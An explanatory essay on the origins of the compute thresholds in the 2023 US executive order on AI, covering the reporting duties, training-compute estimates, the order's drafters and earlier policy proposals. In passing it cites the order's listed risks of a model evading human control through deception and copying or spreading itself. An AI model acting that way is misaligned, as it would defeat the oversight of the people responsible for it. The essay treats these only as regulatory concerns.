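# How the compute numbers in the October 2023 US executive order on AI were chosen

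## What the three numbers measured and what they required

Executive Order 14110 was a US presidential directive to federal agencies about the development and use of artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Most of the order set tasks for government departments, but Section 4.2 also required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from private companies that were building very large AI models, and from anyone who owned a very large group of connected computers, known as a cluster (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

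Three numbers determined who had to report. The requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The threshold was 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, meaning strings that record DNA, RNA or proteins, and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. Section 4.2 contains no explanation of how these figures were chosen.

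### Operations, training compute and speed

An operation is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI training mostly uses floating-point numbers, which are written like scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. One step with such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The order counted integer operations, which use only whole numbers, the same way. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that regulators count operations of any type because floating-point arithmetic dominates training now but may not always.

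During training, a model processes large amounts of data and a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process, like the total distance a car has covered.

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI training, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. One A100 would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, and 10,000 of them would need about a year. Real training runs take longer because chips achieve only a share of their theoretical maximum speed, which engineers call utilisation.

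The order's numbers are easy to misread because their notation is similar. The cluster threshold, 10^20, is a rate, so it can't be directly compared with the other two, though it looks like the smallest. A cluster at that threshold could in theory do the A100's week of work in about two seconds.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

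C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. A token is a small piece of data, for text usually a word or part of a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues obtained the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by counting the operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

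The formula leaves out part of the cost of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. For GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, the omission matters little. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put attention at typically under 10% of the total for models of the kind they analysed. Their largest version of GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

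6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 operations

GPT-3's training compute was about 318 times less than the general threshold of 10^26 operations, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *The AI Executive Order*. It was about three times the biological threshold, but that threshold did not apply because GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text.

The formula is still in standard use. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to a range of open models. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it counts only the active parameters in N. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its estimate comes to 1.3 × 10^24. Counting all 400 billion parameters would make the estimate about thirty times higher.

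The order did not specify how to count operations or whether to include the compute for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out, partly because it usually adds only around 1% (up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model). Counts could also differ by a factor of two, depending on whether a multiplication followed by an addition, which chips often perform as a single step, counted as one operation or two. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that ran the reporting scheme, counted the pair as two, as the formula does.

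### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two sets of reporting duties. The first fell on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large, broadly trained models that could be dangerous in certain ways. Such companies had to tell the government about:

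- current and planned training, including the physical security and cybersecurity that protected it
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how the company protected them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and any measures the company had taken in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any test results they already had on four specific dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

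The second set of duties applied to any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster", whether or not they were training a model. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Section 4.2(b) then supplied the numbers. The table gives their conditions, together with those of a separate duty on cloud providers in section 4.2(c).

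| Subject | Amount of computing | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training | None |
| Biological model | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations in training | Training used "primarily biological sequence data" |
| Cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI | Machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 Gbit/s |
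| Foreign customer's model on a US cloud service | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Training takes place on a cluster that meets the cluster conditions |

Some of this wording is loose. The order defines "omics" and "synthetic biology" but not "biological sequence data", and it sets no percentage for "primarily". The cluster conditions are more precise. Two machines count as "transitively connected" if a chain of fast connections links them, even without a direct cable. The test was theoretical maximum speed, so an owner could not avoid it by running the machines slowly or leaving them idle.

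All of these numbers, set in section 4.2(b), were defaults that applied only "until such technical conditions are defined". Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to define those conditions, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. The Secretary could therefore have replaced any of the numbers without a new executive order.

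Crossing a threshold also had limited consequences. A developer did not need a licence or the government's approval to train or release a model, and an owner did not need permission to run a cluster. Heim and Koessler observe that section 4.2 did not even require companies to carry out red-team tests or secure their model weights, only to report what they had done. They still expected the reporting requirement to put strong pressure on companies, since few would want to tell a regulator that they had done nothing.

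### The legal authority for the reports

A president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only if the Constitution or Congress has granted the power to do so. For the reports on models and clusters, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on the capacity of American industry to support national defence. Section 705 of the act allows the president to obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and since 2003 it has expressly covered studies of the country's industrial base. A person who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government must generally keep its information secret.

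An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS. The bureau sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline.

Whether the law reached this far was disputed. Morrison Foerster pointed out in November 2023 that the president's main powers under the act depend on a connection to national defence, and left open whether these disclosures had one. The Mercatus Center, a policy research centre at George Mason University, argued that Biden had stretched the statute beyond its text and history.

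In its 2024 proposed rule, BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know which companies can build the most capable models and whether those models are reliable and secure enough for defence work. It added that adversaries might use such models to develop weapons. This argument supports questions about security and reliability better than it supports a general interest in AI safety. But section 705 is worded broadly, and the duties in section 4.2(a) only required companies to provide information, which is what section 705 most plainly allows the government to request.

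### The separate duty on cloud providers

Section 4.2(c) directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to file a report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that might be capable of helping with cyberattacks or similar malicious activity. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to pass the same information to the US provider, and section 4.2(d) called for further rules requiring them to verify who their customers were.

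This duty rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. On the day he signed the order, Biden sent the Speaker of the House a letter that tied the duty to an emergency over malicious cyber activity that dated from 2015. The letter is printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

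To meet the default test, a model had to both require more than 10^26 operations and be trained on a cluster that met the speed, location and networking conditions. A training run of that size on a slower cluster would not count. The test did not include the biological threshold, so a foreign customer could have trained a protein model with 10^24 operations without triggering a report from the provider. Here too, the Secretary could substitute other conditions.

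### Dual-use foundation models and the need for a measurable stand-in

The reporting duties for developers were about dual-use foundation models, and the order defined these mostly by what they can do. Under section 3(k), such a model is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (it learns from raw data without human labels), contains "at least tens of billions of parameters" and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of that risk:

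- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

The part about dangerous tasks is difficult to apply because nobody can test whether a model can help a non-expert make a weapon until the model exists. Yet the order required companies to report planned training, and to describe the security around a run while it was still going on. Companies therefore needed some way to tell before training whether a model was likely to qualify.

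Training compute suits that purpose because a developer can calculate it from the planned number of parameters and tokens. It is also somewhat related to ability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as training compute grows, over more than six orders of magnitude. Heim and Koessler add that compute is cheap to measure, that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it, and that a developer who reduces it to avoid regulation will usually end up with a weaker model.

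Heim and Koessler also acknowledge that compute is a weak measure, calling it a "very crude proxy for risk." Compute is related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, but each link is imperfect. Models get worse at some tasks as they grow, and better algorithms let later developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter to select models for closer testing, and they think the order largely did this.

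An alternative to setting compute thresholds is to test capabilities directly, as a later order proposes. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to identify models of concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order's review of new models is voluntary.

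Lawyers disagreed about how the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Executive Order 14110 related to the order's numbers. Morrison Foerster thought any model over a threshold probably counted as one automatically. In *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the law firm Covington interpreted the duties as covering models that presented a serious risk and also met the technical conditions. BIS later described its proposed rule in terms closer to Covington's.

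For general models, the choice makes little difference to the size requirement. By the 6ND estimate, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, while the largest training set in the *ÜberWeb* list has 36 trillion. For biological models, the choice could matter a great deal. One with 5 billion parameters would pass 10^23 operations after about 3.3 trillion tokens. It would still be too small, and quite possibly too specialised, to meet the definition in section 3(k), so on Covington's reading its developer would not have had to report anything.

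## Who drafted the order and whom the White House consulted

Bruce Reed, a White House deputy chief of staff, led the work on Executive Order 14110. Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had put him in charge of the administration's AI strategy, according to Politico's profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, published the week of the signing. Reed and a small group of White House officials took advice from AI companies, campaign groups and researchers, including staff of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that manages four research centres for the federal government.

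Published accounts connect many of these people with the order as a whole or with the reporting scheme in section 4.2, but connecting anyone with a particular number is much harder. The best evidence is that Jeff Alstott of RAND suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations in Senate testimony on 19 September 2023, almost six weeks before Biden signed the order.

### The White House team

Reed was a policy generalist. He had worked on welfare reform under President Clinton, served as Vice President Biden's chief of staff, and helped write California's 2018 privacy law. He told Politico that people can make policy about a technology without understanding how it works, and that a "common-sense view" of its benefits and harms is enough. He is therefore unlikely to have worked out the thresholds himself, though he may well have approved them.

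By October 2023, Reed was chairing meetings of senior officials on AI, scheduled three times a week in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. Regular members included Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council; and Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department would later run the reporting scheme, had also taken part.

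The national security officials worried about military uses of AI by China and Russia, and about powerful systems spreading to smaller states and terrorists, while the economic policy officials worried that governments would overregulate American companies. This group could have settled the thresholds, since it included the people with a stake in them, but Politico did not report that it discussed compute.

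Politico's profile comes closest to the subject in its account of a cabinet meeting that summer. Members tried ChatGPT, and one asked it to make a bioweapon, which it could not do. Biden then gave the cabinet a list of questions to study, including how to classify the power of emerging AI models and how patent law applies to what AI produces. "Classify the power" could refer equally well to training compute or to tests of what a model can do. Politico did not report who took on the classification question or what they concluded.

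The team's best-known specialist was Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who had joined the White House in 2021 and worked on technology at the National Security Council. He became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to a Washington AI Network podcast (2024). On the podcast, he called Elizabeth Kelly "a key partner in the executive order". Kelly later led the AI Safety Institute, the government body set up after the order to study and test AI models.

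Buchanan had been interested in compute for years. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he traced this interest to the 2020 scaling-laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues and the release of GPT-3 that same year. In the summer of 2020, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American policymakers should pay less attention to data and more to computing power. He spent much of 2021 and 2022 working on the restrictions on advanced chip exports to China that the administration introduced in October 2022.

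A senior adviser already believed that compute was the main driver of AI progress, and he had experience writing rules that depended on technical limits. This helps explain why the order used compute, but not why the limits in section 4.2 were 10^26, 10^23 and 10^20 rather than, say, ten times higher or lower.

Buchanan's later interviews add little on that point. He told the Washington AI Network how the order used the Defense Production Act and how the AI Safety Institute's standards would inform the government's questions to companies, but he did not discuss how the White House chose the numbers. At a December 2024 event, recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he described the order as a more concrete version of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 White House document, and said that the same people wrote both. He told ChinaTalk that technical parameters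 for chip exports were difficult to choose and that he would love "mulligans" (second attempts) to get them right. He thought the administration should have used a measure of performance density for those exports from the start.

### Companies and other outside groups

In spring 2023, Reed met Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit Reed had helped set up in 2018. They told him that new AI tools would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code almost instantly and imitate a person's voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that the technology would have very large effects. Cyberattacks later appeared in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but many people were raising that danger in 2023, so its inclusion can't be traced to Harris's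 warning.

In May, the White House invited the heads of four companies developing the most advanced models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Officials asked them to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might agree to. This led to the voluntary commitments the White House announced in July, which included testing models before release.

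Buchanan described the order as building on those commitments, which had covered safety tests. The order required companies to give the government much more detailed information about the tests. The companies therefore influenced early on what the reporting scheme covered. Neither Buchanan's account to the Washington AI Network nor Politico's profile of Reed connects any of the four companies with a compute threshold.

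The White House also consulted people outside these companies. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *White House Moves to Regulate AI* that the order followed six months of consultation with the AI community and others, which would mean the consultation began around the time of the May meeting. Buchanan said Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, had visited the White House to talk about risks and benefits. Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Politico in late summer that she and her allies were trying to keep the administration focused on algorithmic bias. These groups disagreed about which dangers mattered most, and Reed said his job was to lose sleep over both present and future harms.

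The White House had a practical reason to look outside the government. Jason Matheny, the president and chief executive of RAND, told a Senate committee on 8 March that the expertise needed to assess AI technologies is concentrated in the private sector (Matheny, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, RAND, 2023). Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official who testified alongside Alstott in September, said that both of them had recently left government and had seen "a dramatic shortage of AI talent" there (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Advanced Technology*, official hearing record, 2023).

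### RAND's part in the drafting

RAND was well placed to help because some of its staff had recently worked in the White House. Matheny held senior technology posts there from March 2021 to June 2022. Alstott had worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council before joining RAND as a senior information scientist.

In December 2023, Politico reported on RAND's role. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 that Politico had found that RAND's "senior information scientist" and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz did not name the scientist in that passage, but the title is Alstott's.

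Cruz also wrote that, days before the signing, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. After Biden left office, a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

These statements can both be true of Matheny, since his staff could have worked on the order without him, but they differ on how much RAND wrote. That matters for the origin of the numbers because a full draft of section 4.2 would probably have contained thresholds, or at least blanks for them, while a set of initial recommendations might not have. Even if Politico's stronger account is right, RAND's documented link is to section 4 as a whole. Cruz's letter does not mention 10^26 or either of the other numbers.

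### Alstott's testimony compared with the order

Alstott's own written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), is more specific and makes six recommendations. He wanted the government to oversee AI hardware, the training of models and their release, because nobody can effectively stop a model from spreading once its developer has published it online. The table compares his recommendations with the nearest parts of the order.

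| Alstott's recommendation | Nearest part of the order | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Owners should report large clusters (for example, those with over 10,000 advanced AI chips), secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Section 4.2(a) on clusters; sections 4.2(c) and (d) on cloud services | The order measured clusters by speed, did not require owners to secure them, and limited the customer rules to foreign users |
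| Developers should protect frontier models from theft and leaks; the threshold "could be" more than 10^26 operations | Section 4.2(a) on models | The order used the same number, but only required companies to report their security measures |
| Independent assessors should check frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Section 4.2(a) on red-team tests | Companies reported their own test results, and the government gained no power to hold a model back |
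| Companies and government should have a legal safe harbour for sharing safety and security problems | None in section 4.2 | Companies had to report to the government, with some protection for confidential information |
| Providers of gene synthesis services and devices should check who their customers are | Section 4.4(b) on synthetic DNA and RNA | The order called for a screening framework and tied federal research funding to it |
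| Providers should screen genetic material above a certain length (for example, 50 base pairs) for dangerous sequences | Section 4.4(b) | The order set no length |

Cruz overstated the overlap when telling Matheny that the order "captures all six" of these recommendations. Section 4.2 has no safe harbour, and the order took up the other proposals only in a weaker form.

The similarity is still striking, especially for the general threshold, where Alstott and the order used the same number and expressed it in "operations" for a model's training. Alstott described a model of that size as "several times larger than any AI system made before". When Biden signed the order, a senior official, whom CIO Dive did not name, similarly said that the threshold was not expected to apply to any system then on the market.

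Alstott's testimony does not contain the other two numbers. He described the size of clusters by their number of chips. If the ten thousand chips in his example were Nvidia A100s, their combined maximum speed would be about 3 × 10^18 operations per second. That is roughly a thirtieth of the order's cluster threshold of 10^20, so the threshold isn't a simple conversion of his example into A100s.

The missing biological threshold is more surprising, because biological weapons were the danger Alstott discussed at greatest length. He wrote that existing models could already help non-state groups plan and carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. At the hearing, he said RAND was running an experiment to compare how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon. Yet he did not propose a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data. His proposals specific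 to biology dealt with the companies and machines that make DNA.

Alstott's testimony shows only that someone reported to have helped with section 4 was using the figure of 10^26 in public before the signing. Politico's report of his involvement, as Cruz relayed it, makes it plausible that he supplied the figure. But officials were already working on the order by the time he testified, so he could have heard it from them. He and the White House could also have taken it from the same earlier proposal. They might even have arrived at it separately, since 10^26 is a round power of ten and both could have been looking for a figure somewhat above the largest existing model.

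In his spoken statement, Alstott referred to models "several times larger than any AI system made today" instead of giving the figure. He was probably simplifying for his audience, and Senator Mitt Romney told the witnesses soon afterwards that he had understood about half of their recommendations. Alstott also told Senator Maggie Hassan that the government needed a way to decide which models to check before it could give them "a green light or a red light". His threshold was therefore meant to select models for assessment, much as Heim and Koessler later recommended, although the order did not provide for refusing approval to a model.

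### The final weeks

On 22 September, three days after the hearing, Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* described part of the coming order. According to people familiar with the order, it would direct the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon to disclose when a customer bought computing resources "beyond a certain threshold". Semafor gave no figure for the threshold and warned that the details could still change.

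The proposal resembled the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check their clients and report large cash transactions. Microsoft had suggested such a rule for AI in a policy document, and Semafor reported that OpenAI and RAND had been calling for something similar. This is the clearest evidence that AI companies supported part of section 4.2, but it concerns only the duty on cloud providers, not the compute threshold that triggered it.

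Semafor's reporter wrote as though the Commerce Department would choose the threshold after the order came out. If that was the plan in September, officials may have added the default numbers during the next five weeks. The evidence for this is thin. The story dealt only with cloud services, and the reporter could have written the same story about a draft that, like the final order, set a default threshold and let the department replace it.

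Some objections to the approach were already public. Semafor's reporter pointed out that algorithms were improving so fast that a threshold could be out of date by the time the department chose it. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, argued that a compute rule would miss harmful tools such as facial recognition, which need much less computing power. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, understood why the government wanted to know what adversaries were building, but said "the details are really going to matter".

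At a cabinet meeting in early October, Biden predicted that AI would affect every part of the government, according to Politico's profile of Reed. By 23 October, the White House had a 111-page draft. Bloomberg Government, a news service, obtained a copy and reported on it four days later, in Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023). The draft required developers of powerful AI systems to report their training and testing processes, so the basic reporting scheme had been drafted at least a week before the signing. Bloomberg's opening summary gave no compute figure, so it is unclear from the summary whether the draft already contained the three numbers.

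The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) also listed the signed order as 111 pages long, which suggests that officials made few large changes in the last week. But they could have changed an exponent or filled in a blank without adding a page.

Biden signed the order on 30 October. The process had taken about six months from the May meeting with the chief executives, which is fast for a document of this size. Buchanan recalled that Zients and other senior staff had insisted on speed from an early stage because they thought the government would otherwise fall behind the technology. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported the same concern on the day of the signing, with the line "We can't move at a normal government pace" in its headline. The hurry may be one reason the order gave default numbers and left the Commerce Department to replace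 them.

### The dispute over outside influence

Critics were objecting to the people who advised Washington on AI before Biden signed the order. A mid-October *Fortune* article (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised a Politico investigation into Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said the fellows belonged to a network that had ties to leading AI companies and was steering policy towards its own concerns.

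After the order, the criticism extended to RAND. In his letter to Matheny, Cruz argued that the order would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies, and that RAND had links with the companies that stood to gain. He listed several connections:

- Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on potential risks from advanced AI.
- Matheny was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in overseeing the company. Cruz cited Anthropic's announcement of 19 September 2023, the same day as Alstott's testimony.
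- Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.
- Matheny was on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which received money from Open Philanthropy and placed AI staff in federal agencies and in think tanks such as RAND.

Parts of the letter are unreliable. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, but its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Much of the letter is about social media and alleged government censorship, neither of which bears on compute thresholds. The connections between Matheny, RAND and Anthropic are more relevant. If RAND staff wrote drafts of section 4 while Matheny, their chief executive, helped oversee a company that the section would regulate, the public had a legitimate interest in knowing that.

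Using documents it obtained under freedom of information law, the Washington Examiner extended the argument to Buchanan in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026). It reported that Matheny, while at the White House, had hired Buchanan from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny was the founding director of the centre, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

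The government hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets it borrow specialists from universities and other organisations. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. The reimbursement weakens the suggestion that a donor was paying for a White House official.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had scrupulously followed the law and ethics rules, and that he answered only to Biden and senior White House officials. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner also asked RAND for a comment from Matheny, but its article contains no reply. The Examiner acknowledged that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to the centre do not prove that donors dictated their views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

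The personnel documents concern Matheny's time at the White House, which ended more than a year before Biden signed the order. The Examiner's main example of Buchanan's influence is the restriction on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. Its report does not connect Buchanan, Open Philanthropy or Anthropic with 10^26 operations or either of the other numbers. In 2025, after leaving government, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he was advising Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies.

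The general threshold is also an odd choice for anyone who wanted to shield large AI companies from competition. A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would first affect the companies that could afford the biggest training runs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and would exempt smaller rivals. Cruz could reply that a large company can absorb the cost of reporting more easily than a newcomer that grows to the same size, and that the lower biological threshold might cover smaller developers. But if outside funding affected the numbers, it was more likely through a shared belief that the largest future models posed the greatest danger than through an attempt to burden competitors.

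Cruz asked RAND to explain in detail its role in drafting the order, and to name all staff, fellows and consultants who had worked on it or advised anyone in the federal government about it before publication. He set a deadline of 27 September 2024.

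## Earlier proposals that used similar numbers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the figure of 10^26 operations twice. The white paper came out on 6 July 2023, more than two months before Alstott suggested that threshold to the Senate in September and almost four months before Biden signed the order. The figure was already in the first version, so it wasn't added later to match the order.

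The idea of overseeing AI through the size of training runs was a little older than the order. In March 2023, Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that AI chips should save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could later check whether a large run had followed agreed rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the order as the first "living example" of a compute threshold, though scholars and AI companies had already supported the idea.

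### The frontier AI regulation paper

Anderljung and colleagues wrote about "frontier AI models", meaning highly capable, broadly trained models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting duties for developers, and possibly licences. They gave no compute figure in the main text, but suggested that regulators might start with models trained using "some very large amount" of computing. They added that it was not their role to decide exactly which models to cover.

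The figure appears only in Appendix A, which discusses how to make this loose definition precise enough for law. Section A.4 covers the difficulty of judging a model's dangers before training. Anderljung and colleagues write, "We do not have a definite recommendation," and then go through some options.

One option in the paper is to treat any broadly trained model that used more than a certain amount of training compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. The paper argues that such a rule would be simple and objective, and that companies able to afford so much compute could also afford to comply. To allow for better algorithms, it suggests lowering the threshold over time by a formula tied to benchmark results, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. It also points out that a developer could release a model just below the threshold and someone else could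 train it further, past the threshold. Some minimal rules on open release might therefore have to start one or two powers of ten lower.

The other main option is for a regulator to identify the most capable models already shown to be safe, and regulate only models expected to be more capable. This has no fixed number, so it would keep up with the technology, but the regulator would have to judge which differences between two models matter, often from commercially sensitive information.

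The figure appears a second time at the end of the section, where Anderljung and colleagues recommend clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. They suggest that an initial exemption for models below "(say) 1E26 FLOP" could be appropriate, mainly to protect small and academic developers. A footnote estimates that this much compute would cost nearly $100 million or more.

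The footnote is the closest thing in the paper to a reason for choosing 10^26. All the other arguments would support 10^25 or 10^27 equally well, and the words "for example" and "(say)" suggest that the figure was meant as an illustration.

The paper has 24 authors. Eight gave an affiliation with an AI company: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield with OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho with Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz with Microsoft, and Sara Hooker with Cohere For AI. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, contributed while working as a contractor for OpenAI. The remaining authors came from:

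- policy organisations: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Brookings Institution, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Convergence Analysis, the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation and the Collective Intelligence Project
- universities: Cambridge, Harvard, Toronto, Virginia, Washington, and California at Los Angeles
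- a law firm, Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld.

No author listed an affiliation with RAND, Anthropic or a US government body. A note on contributions credits Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe, two of whom were at OpenAI, with significant work that included writing and research. But according to the paper, not every author endorsed every claim and their employers had not endorsed any of it, so the figure can't be treated as OpenAI's official position.

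### Submissions to the government

OpenAI had put an official position in writing three weeks earlier, on 12 June, when it answered a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department. *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) calls the scale of a developer's computing resources "a promising basis" for extra duties on companies like OpenAI. It also supports registration and licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, which is close to the relative option in the white paper's appendix. OpenAI named no amount of compute, and no other company is known to have named one in a submission that year.

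The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy separately asked for comments on national AI priorities, and researchers connected with the white paper sent at least two replies. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) wrote on 7 July that developers should have to report training runs above "a certain threshold", which they did not specify. They were most worried about models trained with substantially more compute than any before. They also recommended that cloud providers check the identity of customers buying very large amounts of compute.

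In the other reply, *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) proposed on 20 July that the government set technical thresholds for frontier models and eventually license developers above them. In a footnote, they estimated that a threshold for capturing the next generation of models would be around 10^27 bit operations.

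This looks ten times higher than the order's figure, but the unit is different. Bit operations come from US export controls on chips, and count each operation in proportion to the length of the numbers involved. An operation on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training large models at the time, counts as 16 bit operations:

10^27 ÷ 16 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

With 8-bit numbers, which newer chips can also use, the result would be about 1.25 × 10^26. The order's general threshold falls between the two results.

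Fist and colleagues put the cost of such a model at around $100 million, as the white paper's footnote did for 10^26. Fist co-wrote both texts, so neither estimate independently confirms the other. But the dollar figure suggests another way to arrive at 10^26. Someone could start with a budget that only a few companies could afford, multiply it by the number of operations a dollar buys (about 10^18 by the white paper's estimate), and round the result.

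Both replies cited the white paper as forthcoming, so the White House science office had a reference to it by mid-July. The office's director, Arati Prabhakar, was later a regular member of the group that Reed chaired. It is not known whether anyone at the office looked up the paper and read its appendix.

### The voluntary commitments and their relative test

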